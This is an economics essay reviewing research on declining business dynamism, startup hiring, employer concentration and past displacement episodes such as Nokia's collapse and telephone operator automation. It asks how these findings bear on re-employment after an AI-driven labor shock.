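In the working version of their paper, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) compared how fast plants added workers over the following year if they were average for their industry or one standard deviation more productive. Among plants of young high-tech manufacturers, the more productive plants grew faster by 13 percentage points in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 9 in the 2000s. Among plants of older high-tech firms, the gap went from 6 to 5 to 3. A more productive young plant with 100 employees would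 have added 16 more workers than its average rival in the 1990s, but only 9 more in the 2000s. The response of investment at young high-tech plants also fell, from about 8 points to 3, so firms didn't switch to buying machines instead.

To find out why, Cooper and colleagues built a model of a manufacturing plant's hiring decisions, fitted it separately to the 1980s and the 2000s, and tested four possible causes: different shocks, more impatient managers, more market power, and higher costs of changing the size of the workforce. Higher adjustment costs explained most of the weaker response, and market power explained very little. The share of employment at plants that kept their headcount nearly unchanged over a year rose from about 20 to 24 percent.

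The reason those costs rose is less clear. Akcigit and Ates list several possible causes, including occupational licensing, which covers about a quarter of US workers, employment protection rules, and contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. All three would make it harder for a displaced worker to move, regardless of demand.

This explanation is the most directly relevant to an AI labor shock, because firms that become more productive with AI would expand less than they once did for the same productivity gain. The same costs also discourage layoffs, so firms may shrink by hiring less, as the Danish AI adopters did.

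### Which explanation has the best support?

The estimated contributions add up to well over 100 percent because each team tests its favored cause in its own model. Slower labor force growth explains half or all of the fall in entry, slower knowledge diffusion explains more than 70 percent of most trends, and firms' weaker responses to productivity shocks explain much of the fall in job reallocation. Akcigit and Ates compare seven causes, but slower labor force growth is not among them, so their result can't show that diffusion matters more.

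Demography is the best-supported explanation for the fall in entry. Births decades earlier largely determined the change in the labor force, the comparison of states supports the mechanism, and demography accounts for the stable size and survival of new firms. It explains less of the fall in job reallocation. Hopenhayn and colleagues attribute 32 percent of that fall to the aging of firms, and Decker and colleagues attribute only a quarter. Most of the fall therefore happened among firms of the same age. A purely demographic account fits high-tech industries especially poorly, because startup activity and reallocation there rose through the 1980s and 1990s, while labor force growth was already slowing, and fell only after 2000.

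The finding of weaker responses can be true even if, as Karahan and colleagues stress, incumbents of a given age behave much as they used to on average. If one five-year-old firm grows by 20 percent and another doesn't grow at all, their average growth is 10 percent. If two five-year-old firms later grow by 12 and 8 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the better firm is hiring fewer people.

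The falling entry rate, the best-known sign of declining dynamism, is therefore weak evidence that displaced workers have fewer openings to compete for. The weaker hiring response of productive firms is better evidence, though the most detailed estimates cover only manufacturing and end in 2010. The argument that entrenched incumbents caused the decline relies on a diffusion rate that nobody has observed and on markups that may partly reflect how economists measure them.

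## Do young firms hire people who have lost their jobs?

A shortage of young firms harms displaced workers only if those firms would have hired them. Young firms do create many jobs. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2013) used US Census data to examine the popular belief that small businesses create most new jobs. Small firms as a group grew faster than large ones because many of them were new, and the difference disappeared among firms of the same age.

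Suppose a town has 20 old shops with five workers each. Two new shops open with four workers each, while the old shops' headcount stays the same. Employment at small firms rises by 8 percent, entirely because of the new shops.

But net job creation is a poor guide to a job seeker's chances. A startup's first-year contribution can't be negative, even if it soon closes. Startups may also hire people who already have jobs.

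### Who gets the jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from West Germany. *Do startups provide employment opportunities for disadvantaged workers?* (Fackler, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) uses social security records to compare the workers hired by young plants (in their first five years) and older plants from 2003 to 2014. About 93 percent of the new plants were independent firms rather than branches of existing ones.

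The sample included one in ten young plants and one in twenty older ones, so multiplying their hires by 10 and 20 respectively gives a rough estimate of how much of the hiring young plants did. The four economists did not publish this estimate.

| Type of hire | Share of young plants' hires | Share of older plants' hires | Young plants' part of all such hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 100% | 100% | about 17% |
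| From unemployment | 21.7% | 17.0% | about 20% |
| From a plant that closed that year | 15.0% | 7.6% | about 30% |

The last row counts only people who had worked before. Young plants were therefore nearly twice as important to workers from closed plants as to job seekers in general. Older plants still hired about 70 percent of the workers from closed plants.

The difference for workers from closed plants persists after adjusting for age, education, industry, region and work history. Among experienced hires, those whose last workplace had closed were 12 percentage points more likely than others to be joining a young plant. For people hired from unemployment, the gap was only 1.4 points, and it disappeared among plants with 20 or fewer employees. Young plants may therefore be more likely to hire the unemployed mostly because they are small.

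The figure for closed plants may be too high. Fackler and colleagues excluded plants where more than 30 percent of the first employees had come from the same workplace, to avoid mistaking a reorganized business for a new one, but they exempted plants that began with three people or fewer. If a hairdresser closes one salon and opens another with the same two assistants, the data could show a closure followed by a startup that hired two displaced workers.

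Research elsewhere in Europe is broadly consistent with the German results. Fackler and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people who had to change jobs because their firm closed were more likely to join new firms, and a Danish study in which unemployed people were more likely to become a new firm's first employee. Young German plants were less likely than older ones to hire people entering their first job, partly because older plants train more apprentices. But in the United States, young firms hire disproportionately many young workers. More startups might therefore do more for school-leavers shut out of jobs by AI in the United States than in Germany.

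*The Role of Vacancy Posting and Unemployed Hiring in Start-up Success* (Angel, Eppel and colleagues, 2025) covers 61,669 Austrian startups that hired at least five workers by the end of their second calendar year. On average, about 30 percent of first-year hires came from registered unemployment, and 82 percent of the firms hired at least one unemployed person. The analysis has no comparison with older firms, so it doesn't show whether these shares are unusually high. Hotels, restaurants and construction companies made up 44 percent of the sample, and these industries often lay people off between seasons, so some of the unemployed hires may have been seasonal workers between jobs.

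Hiring unemployed people had no clear relationship with the survival of these startups over the first year as a whole. However, startups that hired an unemployed person in their first six months were 11 percent more likely to close at any given time, while those that hired one in the next six months were 17 percent less likely to. Angel and colleagues suggest that the first hires fill key positions for which unemployed applicants are less suitable. Another possibility is that a startup still recruiting after six months is usually doing well.

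### Why established firms' rejections matter

Young firms may hire displaced workers because they can't attract anyone else. They have no reputation, often pay less and may soon close. In *The Role of Young Firms as Employers of Marginalized Workers*, Hwang and Wallskog (2026) tested a version of this idea among US workers with criminal convictions. They followed people in four states from 2010 to 2017, so they could compare the same person before and after a conviction.

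A conviction raised the probability of working at a young firm by about 1 percentage point, or 21 percent of the average. Young firms mentioned background checks in job advertisements less often than established firms did. The shift towards young firms was strongest for the offenses that employers most avoid. It was weaker in places that restricted early questions about criminal records and where employers were competing hard for workers. Hwang and Wallskog conclude that young firms hire workers whom established firms have rejected, mostly because young firms struggle to compete for other applicants.

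Most displaced workers have no criminal record, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to them. The mechanism might still apply if employers screen out people with a long gap in employment or experience in a declining occupation. Then young firms would matter most when jobs are scarce and established employers can be choosy, as they might be after a large AI labor shock. But startups are also especially vulnerable in downturns, so they might have fewer vacancies when displaced workers need them most.

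Hwang and Wallskog also compared counties, using each county's past mix of industries to predict how many jobs young firms would provide. Counties with more young-firm jobs had higher employment among people with records. Overall employment was also higher, but by much less. This is some of the best evidence that young firms provide work that established firms would not have offered.

### Pay and job security

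Jobs at startups tend to pay less, partly because startups are small. In the German hiring records, men at plants with fewer than five employees had starting pay about a third lower than similar men at plants with 500 or more. Among plants of the same size, men joining young ones earned 3.4 percent less, while women's pay was about the same or slightly higher. Men who had been unemployed started on about 10 percent less at any plant, and about 1 percent less again if the plant was young.

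A low starting wage would matter less if it led to a good career. To see whether it does, Fackler, Hölscher and colleagues (2021), in *Does working at a start-up pay off?*, followed for ten years Germans who joined newly founded establishments between 2000 and 2004. They compared them with people who joined older employers, giving more weight to those who resembled the startup workers so that the two groups matched in characteristics such as age, sex and qualifications.

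The people who joined startups had lower daily wages and yearly incomes, were employed for fewer days, and received unemployment benefits for longer. These disadvantages lasted throughout the ten years and applied to every group of workers examined. Neither changing employers later nor joining a startup that survived closed the gap.

Evidence from other countries is more mixed. A Danish study that Fackler and colleagues cite also found that people who joined young firms earned less over ten years. In Britain, young firms paid new hires slightly more, but wages then rose faster at mature firms. One US study found that young firms paid less before adjusting for differences between workers and between firms, but slightly more after.

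These comparisons are most useful to someone with offers from both a startup and an established firm. A displaced worker may have to choose between a startup job and unemployment. Among the Americans with convictions, those at young firms were more likely to lose work later than those at established firms, but much more likely to be employed in future than those who had no job at the time. Part of each difference probably reflects who gets hired.

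### After Nokia's collapse

The collapse of Nokia's phone business shows in detail what happens when a very large technology employer sheds workers. In 2007, the Finnish company sold half the world's mobile phones and employed about 23,000 people in Finland. Apple launched the iPhone that year, Android phones followed, and by 2013 Nokia's Finnish workforce had fallen to about 5,000.

*The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) traced about 11,800 people who left Nokia in seven rounds of layoffs between 2009 and 2012. Roughly half had a degree, and many of the others had worked on assembly lines. The records don't distinguish people Nokia dismissed from those who accepted 6 to 18 months' salary to leave.

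The table gives their situation three years after the layoff negotiations ended. Students and a few people working at Nokia make up the rest.

| Situation after three years | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Working for another firm | 59% | 68% |
| Unemployed | 25% | 15% |
| Outside the labor force | 12% | 6% |
| Running a new firm | 3% | 9% |

To judge whether these results were unusual, Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared Nokia's workers with people who lost jobs at other Finnish firms around the same time. They matched the groups by age, sex, education, field of study, years of service and county. The differences therefore measure what was particular to leaving Nokia and exclude the losses that both groups suffered from losing their jobs.

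Three years after the layoffs, former Nokia workers were 5 percentage points, or about a third, more likely to be unemployed than the comparison group. Their incomes also fell by about 10 percent more. But they had earned about 10 percent more than the comparison group before the layoffs, and after five years the two groups had similar incomes. Much of the extra loss therefore came from losing Nokia's higher pay.

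Starting firms helped keep Nokia's graduate workers in work but did not restore their pay. They were 4.8 percentage points less likely than similar graduates from other firms to be working for an employer and 4.7 points more likely to be running a new firm. These differences almost cancel out, and the Nokia graduates' unemployment was not clearly higher. Their incomes still fell about 11 percent more than the comparison group's. Nokia workers without degrees were no more likely than their counterparts to start firms, and they were more likely to be unemployed.

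From 2011, Nokia's Bridge program offered coaching, training and grants of €10,000 to €25,000 per founder, for up to four founders per firm. Before Bridge, Nokia's graduates were already 3.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to start a firm. Afterwards the gap was 5.4 points, but the estimated increase is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Relative to the comparison group, workers who left after Bridge began did no better on unemployment or income than those who left before it.

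Firms started by former Nokia workers created some jobs for other people, but not many. The workers founded 362 firms in the year or so around the layoffs. About 40 percent were still operating in their eighth year, with an average of 4.2 employees. That is roughly 600 jobs, or one for every 20 people who had left Nokia. These firms closed more often than other Finnish startups, but the survivors had similar revenue and headcount.

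*Ex-Nokians Eagerly Became Entrepreneurs and Business Angels* (2025), from Finland's ETLA institute, gives a somewhat more positive account. It compares people who left Nokia with people who left other large Finnish high-tech companies. Revenue at the former Nokia employees' startups grew 16 percent faster, though these startups too were less likely to survive. Neither analysis suggests that startups replaced more than a small part of the lost employment.

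Barrios-Fernández and colleagues estimate that €10.6 million in Bridge grants in Finland led to about 60 additional firms. That is about €177,000 per firm, or €1,136 for each month of employment the firms provided over eight years. The calculation depends on an imprecise estimate of Bridge's effect, so the true cost could be much higher. It also counts every month of work as a gain, although some employees would have found jobs elsewhere.

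Most people who left Nokia went to work for another employer, usually an old company. In *Structural change in the ICT sector*, Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen (2022) followed 21,330 people who left between 2009 and 2014. By 2017, 77 percent were in work. Among those working for companies, 20 percent were at companies up to five years old and 63 percent at companies at least eleven years old.

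These figures use each company's age in 2017, so someone who joined a two-year-old firm in 2012 is counted at a seven-year-old one. Young firms may therefore have done more of the original hiring than this measure shows. The sample also includes more than 4,000 people who moved to Microsoft when it bought the phone business, and they didn't have to find a vacancy in the usual way.

### Did layoffs drive the US startup surge?

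If displaced workers commonly joined or started new firms, places with more layoffs might have had a larger surge in business applications after 2020. Decker compared average rates for 2020 to 2023 with those for 2010 to 2019 and found little sign of this. The surge was much more closely related to people quitting than to layoffs.

There are no direct figures for quits by county, so Decker used the number of people leaving jobs beyond what job destruction can explain. In counties where applications per person rose 10 percent more, this measure rose about 1.6 percent more, and job destruction only 0.4 percent more. State data, which count quits and layoffs directly, showed the same result for quits. Decker found no relationship between layoffs and applications across states, but that estimate is imprecise, so a modest link in either direction is possible.

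Decker suggests that many workers quit to join or start new businesses. A strong local economy could also have encouraged both quitting and starting a business. If Decker is right, the new firms mostly recruited people who already had jobs. Displaced workers could still have benefited from the chain of hiring that follows when employers replace workers who leave, but Decker didn't trace who filled the vacated jobs. According to the German hiring research, established firms set off the same chain when they expand by poaching workers.

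The weak link with layoffs seems to conflict with other research, including several studies that Barrios-Fernández and colleagues cite, which finds that losing a job makes people more likely to start a business. Both can be true because few displaced workers start businesses. In the Finnish comparison group, fewer than 4 percent did so within a year. At 4 percent, 100,000 additional layoffs would produce 4,000 founders, equal to less than 1 percent of the number of business applications that Americans filed in September 2026. Layoffs were also unusually low during much of the surge, so Decker's comparison is weak evidence of how people would respond to mass displacement.

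### How much of the hiring do young firms do?

None of these studies measures the share of displaced American workers who find their next job at a young firm. The nearest estimates are about 30 percent for workers from closed plants in West Germany and 20 percent for former Nokia workers who took jobs at companies. The German figure may be too high because reopened businesses can be counted as new, and the Finnish one may be too low because of when firm age is measured. Neither country's labor market closely resembles the American one.

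If young firms hire 30 of every 100 displaced workers, as in the German figure, and their hiring halves, 15 people need to find work elsewhere. If incumbents hire 10 of them, only 5 are left without a job. Estimating how many workers incumbents would hire in this way requires comparing places or periods with more and fewer young firms, because records of who joined which firm can't show it.

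## Do fewer new firms and more concentrated employers slow re-employment?

An ideal test would compare how long similar displaced workers took to find jobs in places that differed only in how many firms were starting up. Economists have mostly relied on less direct evidence. They have compared employment across US states, calculated how much the missing startups would have added to recoveries, and followed laid-off workers in local markets with many or few employers.

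### Comparing states

In *Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance*, Davis and Haltiwanger (2014) asked whether employment falls in states where jobs and workers move around less. Their main measure is the worker reallocation rate (hires plus separations as a share of employment), which fell nationally from 33.5 percent a quarter in 1999 to 24.1 percent in 2010. Over roughly the same years, the employment rate of 25-year-old men with only a high school education fell from 86 percent to 71 percent.

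They argue that the two declines are connected because openings come up less often in a sluggish market. Someone on the edge of the workforce, such as a 22-year-old without a diploma, then spends longer out of work and gains less experience. Employers also become warier of people who have been jobless for a long time, and some of those people eventually stop looking. In experiments with made-up résumés, employers called back fewer of the long-term jobless applicants, even when the résumés were otherwise the same.

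The two economists tested this with data on 30 states from 1998 to 2011. They compared each state with itself over time and controlled for the business cycle, local demand for labor and the number of children at home. The main difficulty is that causation can also run the other way, because rising employment in a booming state increases hiring. They therefore used only the changes in fluidity that they could predict from a state's mix of ages and education. Young and less educated people change jobs often, so a state with more of them has a more fluid market whether or not it is booming.

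By this method, a one-percentage-point fall in worker reallocation lowered the employment rate of men without a high school diploma by 0.77 points. The drop was 1.43 points for such men under 25 and 0.47 points for women without a diploma. Among college graduates, the estimate for men was smaller, and the estimates for both sexes were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Worker reallocation is a poor measure of business dynamism because it includes people who swap places without any job moving between firms. Davis and Haltiwanger therefore repeated the analysis with the job reallocation rate, for all 50 states from 1987. A one-point fall in that rate lowered the employment rate of men with a high school education by 1.59 points, and the effects were clear for men and women in every education group. The employment changes that these estimates predicted for each state matched the actual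 changes over the whole period from the late 1980s to 2010. They matched poorly within each half of the period, when something else was driving most of the differences between states.

The estimates are also suspiciously large. Applied to the whole national decline in fluidity, they account for basically all of the fall in US employment between 1998 and 2011, which would leave almost nothing for the worst recession in decades to explain. Rogerson, in a commentary on *Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance*, gave three reasons for this:

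- States can gain jobs at each other's expense. If Texas becomes a better place to do business, a chain may open new shops there instead of in Ohio. Texas gains relative to Ohio, but the country may gain little.
- Age and education account for only about a tenth of the differences between states in how much fluidity fell. The estimated effect might apply to as little as a tenth of the national decline.
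- Part of the fall in fluidity after 2007 was a result of the recession, because employers who are not growing don't hire much.

Davis and Haltiwanger accept that their national figures are upper bounds. Their evidence still supports a narrower finding, that young people with little education were less likely to have jobs where fluidity fell because the population was getting older or better educated. Most of that effect came from people leaving the labor force, and much less from higher unemployment.

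### Less movement, for better or worse

Workers might change jobs less because they are happier where they are. Molloy, Smith and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Understanding Declining Fluidity in the U.S. Labor Market* (2016). They combined eight measures, including moves in and out of work, moves between employers, moves between states, and job creation and destruction. The combined measure fell by 10 to 15 percent over three to four decades, and some individual measures fell by as much as 25 percent.

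New hires did not start on higher pay than similar workers once did, and pay did not rise more steeply with time at a firm. At least one of these should have happened if workers and employers had become better matched. But the link between pay and unemployment changed. In the 1980s and 1990s, a worker's pay depended most on the lowest unemployment rate since the worker had joined the firm, so someone who took a poor offer in a slump could get a raise once the economy picked up and other employers made offers. In the 2000s, pay depended more on the unemployment rate in the year of hiring. For a displaced worker, this could matter as much as the length of the search, because low pay accepted in a hurry is more likely to last.

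States where fluidity fell further also had a larger rise in the share of unemployed people who had lost their jobs involuntarily. People may be holding on to jobs they would once have left because they doubt they could find another, or quits may have fallen faster than layoffs for some other reason. Molloy and colleagues conclude that declining fluidity is unlikely to be benign for workers, but they can't identify a clear cause of the decline.

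Later work by three of the same economists is more reassuring. Molloy, Smith and Wozniak (2020), in *Changing Stability in U.S. Employment Relationships*, found that fewer people now cycle through a series of brief jobs, and that workers who recently started a job feel more secure in it than new hires used to. So some of the lost movement was probably of a kind few workers miss. But most people in those surveys had jobs, and this section is about people who have just lost one.

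Displacement can also keep fluidity high. In the 2016 study, fluidity fell less in states that had started with more clerical workers and machine operators, whose jobs were disappearing. Molloy and colleagues suggest that these workers kept measured fluidity higher by moving out of old jobs and into new ones. If AI displaced many office workers, measured fluidity might rise for the same reason, without it becoming easier for anyone to find work.

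### Missing startups and slow recoveries

After the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, US output recovered well before employment did. *Grown-Up Business Cycles* (Pugsley and Şahin, 2014) traces part of this lag to a shortage of new firms. Startups' share of private employment fell from about 4 percent in the early 1980s to just over 2 percent in 2012. The share at firms at least 11 years old rose from around 65 percent in 1987 to almost 80 percent.

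These changes have two effects on recoveries. The direct one is arithmetic. Existing firms as a group usually lose jobs, because closures and cuts outweigh expansions, so the economy depends on startups for its net growth. Suppose startups add 4 percent to employment each year and existing firms lose 2 percent. After a recession that destroys 5 percent of jobs, employment regains its old level in about two and a half years. If startups add only 2.2 percent and existing firms, being older and steadier, lose 1 percent, the same recovery takes more than four years. (The numbers are invented, but Pugsley and Şahin do find that the greater stability of older firms makes up for only part of the missing startup jobs.)

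The other effect is that old firms respond less to the economy. Startups and young firms grow much faster when business is good and much more slowly when it is bad, so this effect alone should give an economy of old firms milder recessions and weaker recoveries. In recessions, the shortage of startups outweighs this effect, and employment falls further. In recoveries, both effects slow job growth.

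Pugsley and Şahin measured the combined effect by calculating the path employment would have taken if jobs at startups had kept growing at 2 percent a year, their average pace in the early 1980s. On that path, employment would have returned to its level before the 2007–09 recession two years sooner.

The calculation doesn't show that job seekers waited two years longer for work, because it ignores labor force growth. When fewer young people enter the workforce, employment can take longer to regain its old peak even if no one searches longer for a job. The published article, *Grown-up Business Cycles* (Pugsley and Şahin, 2019), attributes the startup decline mainly to population change and increased import competition. Import competition is worse for job seekers than population change, because it removes jobs and potential new firms while the workers remain.

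The calculation also counts every extra startup job as a net gain in employment. Some of those startups would have taken customers and staff from existing firms, which would then have grown more slowly. Two years is therefore probably an overestimate of how long the lack of new firms delayed displaced workers.

### What a long search costs

Slow re-employment matters because long spells without work seem to do lasting damage. In *Job Displacement and Job Mobility*, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2021) compared people who left firms that were shedding 30 percent or more of their staff with people who left healthy firms. Their sample covered people aged 25 to 55 in five US states who had been with their employer for at least three years.

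People who found a new job within a quarter lost very little in earnings, whether or not their old firm was in trouble. Those who were out of work for a long time moved to lower-paying firms, and their earnings stayed lower. Among people out of work for the same length of time, displaced workers lost about as much as others who had left their jobs.

Fallick and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the people who search longest simply have the weakest prospects. They compared each person's later earnings with their earlier earnings, and allowed for people whose pay was already on a different path. The pattern held in good years and bad. But they left out anyone who was out of work for more than two years, so the worst cases are missing.

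In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) separated the effect of shorter hours from that of lower hourly wages, using data from Washington State, which requires employers to report hours as well as pay. They followed 2,690 people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later, these workers earned 16 percent less than similar workers who had kept their jobs.

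In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours. By the fifth year, about 70 percent of it came from lower hourly pay, so a person who once earned $1,000 a week and now earned $840 had lost about $110 a week to lower wages and $50 to shorter hours. Lachowska and colleagues then split the loss in hourly wages into three parts:

| Source of the lower hourly wage after five years | Share of the loss |
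|---|---|
| Loss of a good match between worker and employer | 57% |
| Loss of an employer that pays everyone well | 17% |
| Everything else, such as lost seniority or the stigma of a layoff | 26% |

In a good match, a worker is worth more to a particular firm than to others. A payroll clerk with the right temperament for a chaotic family business might be unremarkable anywhere else. About 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as their old ones, but they still lost a lot.

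If match quality is the main loss, finding any job quickly isn't enough to restore earnings. A worker may need to try several employers to find another good fit, which is easier when openings are frequent and moving between firms is common. A less dynamic economy might therefore prolong the loss of earnings even when it doesn't prolong unemployment, though nobody has tested this directly.

The Washington results seem to conflict with the finding that people who change jobs quickly lose little. The choice of workers may explain part of the difference. Lachowska and colleagues restricted their main analysis to people who had claimed unemployment benefits at some point between 2002 and 2014, about a third of the displaced workers. This would exclude many who moved straight into another job. The layoffs also took place in the worst job market in decades.

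Losses also vary enormously among displaced workers. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) estimated each worker's loss individually and found that most recovered quickly, while a small number with catastrophic losses pulled up the average. Age, education and other recorded characteristics explained only a small fraction of the differences. If slower hiring mainly lengthens the longest job searches, catastrophic losses could become much more common even if the average search lengthens only a little.

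### When few employers are hiring

Workers may also get worse job offers when there are fewer employers. Employer concentration is the share of jobs or vacancies in a local labor market held by a few employers. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all employers' shares. The index is 0.05 for twenty employers of equal size and 0.25 for four.

Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, explain the effect on pay with a simple bargaining model. A worker and a firm split the value of what the worker produces, and the split depends on what the worker could get by leaving:

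*w* = *βp* + (1 − *β*)*o*

Here *w* is the wage, *p* the value of the worker's output, *β* the worker's bargaining power and *o* the value of leaving. Someone who leaves draws a vacancy at random, but the old employer won't rehire them, so if they draw its vacancy they end up on unemployment benefits. The chance of this is 1 in 20 with 20 equal employers and 1 in 4 with four. If output is worth 100 a day, benefits pay 40 and *β* is one half, the wage is about 97 with 20 employers and 88 with four.

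In this model, concentration both lowers pay and raises the risk of not finding a job. Schubert and colleagues measured the effect on pay, using online job advertisements for more than 100,000 combinations of occupation and metropolitan area from 2011 to 2019. Local conditions could affect both concentration and wages, so the researchers relied on changes in concentration that came from large firms' hiring decisions elsewhere in the country. For example, if a national hospital chain expands everywhere, its share of nursing vacancies in Tucson will probably rise for reasons largely unrelated to the local economy.

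Moving from a typical labor market to one more concentrated than those of 95 percent of the workers covered lowers wages by 2.6 percent. In the quarter of occupations that people find hardest to leave, including registered nurses and security guards, wages fall by 7.3 percent. In the quarter that people leave most easily, such as bank tellers and counter attendants, the effect is close to zero. More than a tenth of the 117 million workers covered lose at least 2 percent of their wages to concentration, and many of them work in health care.

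Their finding that good alternatives in other local occupations also raise wages may be more relevant to an AI labor shock. In the median occupation, moving from a metropolitan area at the 25th percentile of these alternatives to one at the 75th raises wages by about 4.8 percent. If AI reduced hiring of translators everywhere, the number of firms that used to employ them would matter little compared with what other work they could do nearby and how much it paid.

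Dodini, Lovenheim and colleagues (2023) test this more directly in Norway in *Monopsony, Job Tasks, and Labor Market Concentration*. They grouped occupations into 20 clusters by the tasks they involve, so that a receptionist and an office manager, for example, could count as competing for the same jobs. They then followed workers from establishments that closed or lost at least 30 percent of their staff. Where the concentration index was 0.10 higher, roughly the difference between ten equal employers and five, displaced workers earned 1.78 percent less afterwards and were slightly more likely to work part time.

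Concentration had no significant effect on whether displaced workers found work. This finding is the closest to a direct answer to the question about employers, and it suggests that concentration makes the new job worse without making it much harder to get. The difference in earnings is also small beside the 16 percent that displaced workers lost in Washington, although the studies measure different things in different countries. The loss from concentration grew with education, from 0.7 percent for workers who hadn't finished high school to 4 percent for college graduates, so concentration would reduce earnings more after a shock that fell mostly on educated office workers than after a factory closure.

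A place can depend heavily on one industry and still have many employers. Ueda (2019), in *How Do Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Affect Employment Outcomes after Job Loss?*, studied industries with a large share of local employment, such as software in a town with thirty software firms. Displaced workers from these industries did better than other displaced workers when jobs were plentiful, by 7 to 13 percent of earnings relative to colleagues who had stayed, but worse when jobs were scarce, by 4.5 to 6 percent. Their experience is valuable to neighboring firms only while those firms are hiring, so an AI shock that hit the whole industry at once would remove the advantage.

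National market concentration does not reliably measure displaced workers' options, because it can rise while local concentration falls, as when a national chain opens in a small town. If a city's only two hospitals merge, local nurses have half as many hospital employers to choose from, but national concentration barely changes. The studies of employer concentration also do not show that fewer startups caused it. A town with fewer startups can keep the same number of employers if its existing firms survive longer.

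### If dynamism matters so much, why was unemployment so low?

The US unemployment rate fell to 3.5 percent in 2019 and 3.4 percent in 2023, its lowest since 1969, despite four decades of declining dynamism. Rogerson objected in 2014 that if the decline in fluidity were very harmful, the damage should have appeared by the end of the twentieth century. Fluidity had been falling since the early 1980s, yet the century's last two decades had the strongest employment growth since the Second World War.

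Later events have strengthened the objection. Davis and Haltiwanger warned in 2014 that the United States was unlikely to return to sustained high employment unless it restored labor market fluidity. Job reallocation kept falling, from 12.2 percent of employment a quarter in mid-2013 to 11 percent in early 2026, yet by early 2020 the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work had passed its 2007 peak. That share is a better test of the prediction than the unemployment rate, because most of the harm Davis and Haltiwanger found came from people who stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count. The general prediction was wrong, though some of the harm might persist among young men without diplomas, which an average over the whole population would hide.

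A less dynamic economy displaces fewer people. Davis and Haltiwanger report that falling job destruction accounted for about 55 percent of the drop between 1990 and 2005 in the rate at which experienced workers became unemployed. Rogerson cites research that found very similar unemployment rates in Portugal and the United States, although Portugal had some of the least movement between jobs in the rich world and the United States some of the most.

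Two places with the same unemployment rate can differ in how well they cope with a shock. Suppose two towns have 1,000 workers each. In the first, 20 people lose their jobs each month and take two months to find work. In the second, 10 people lose their jobs each month and take four months. Both towns have 40 people out of work at any time. If AI eliminates another 10 jobs a month in each town and searches take as long as before, unemployment rises to 60 in the first town and 80 in the second. The United States in late 2026 looks more like the second town than it used to, because layoffs are near historic lows and hiring is slow.

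Rogerson conjectured something similar, drawing on an argument about Europe that Paul Krugman made in 1994. European countries already had many of their restrictive labor rules in the 1960s, when their unemployment was as low as America's or lower. The rules seemed to do damage only later, when technology reduced the demand for less skilled workers and wages couldn't adjust. By analogy, low fluidity might do little harm in normal times but slow the recovery from a large shock.

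This defense is plausible, but the American data support it less than one would expect. If declining dynamism had turned the United States into the second town, people should have started taking longer to leave unemployment. Davis and Haltiwanger found no strong trend in the rate at which people left unemployment before the 2007–09 recession, even though job reallocation had been falling for a quarter of a century. Over that period, fewer people lost their jobs, and those who did found new ones about as fast as before.

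Low unemployment therefore refutes the claim that declining dynamism steadily makes it harder to find work, but not the claim that an economy with fewer young firms recovers more slowly after a large shock. The slow recovery of employment after 2009 fits the second claim, but it also followed a financial crisis, a housing collapse and a fall in household spending, any of which could have slowed hiring even in an economy full of startups. The second claim is also hard to test because there have been few large shocks, and they differ in much besides the number of new firms.

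## How were workers absorbed after earlier shocks?

The historical record supports the claim that after a shock, young people who would have taken the vanished jobs can find other work while the people who held those jobs retire early or settle for worse ones. This is weaker than the common argument that workers will adjust to AI because creative destruction has always created new work for those it displaced. A city's employment figures can't show what happened to the displaced workers, because they also count people who were still at school when the shock began. To find out, economists have followed individual workers through several large shocks.

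### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, operators connected telephone calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920, about 4 percent of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. Most operators worked for AT&T, which soon became the country's largest employer. The company then began to install mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took minutes.

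Cities switched to dial telephone service in different years. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, which eliminated about 2 percent of young women's jobs there. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so several women would have started out in each lost job over time.

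Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names on marrying. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. Ten years later, operators over 25 in cities that had automated were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than those in other cities. Operators of any age who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

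These averages understate the harm to women who wanted to keep working. Only about four in ten women in the sample were working a decade later, because many left work when they married or had children, whether or not a machine had replaced them. A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 worked in other industries, mostly in shops, in offices or at private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

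Younger women did better. Their employment rate didn't fall after a changeover, because other occupations added about as many jobs as switchboard work lost.

| Occupation | Change in share of young working women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.5 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.8 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.1 |

Secretarial work paid about as much as operating a switchboard, and restaurant work paid less. Women aged 21 to 25 went into both in about equal numbers, while teenagers went mostly into restaurant work. The estimated change in young women's overall employment is close to zero, but it is slightly too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the entire loss of operator jobs at the usual levels of confidence. The growth in the other occupations makes such a fall unlikely.

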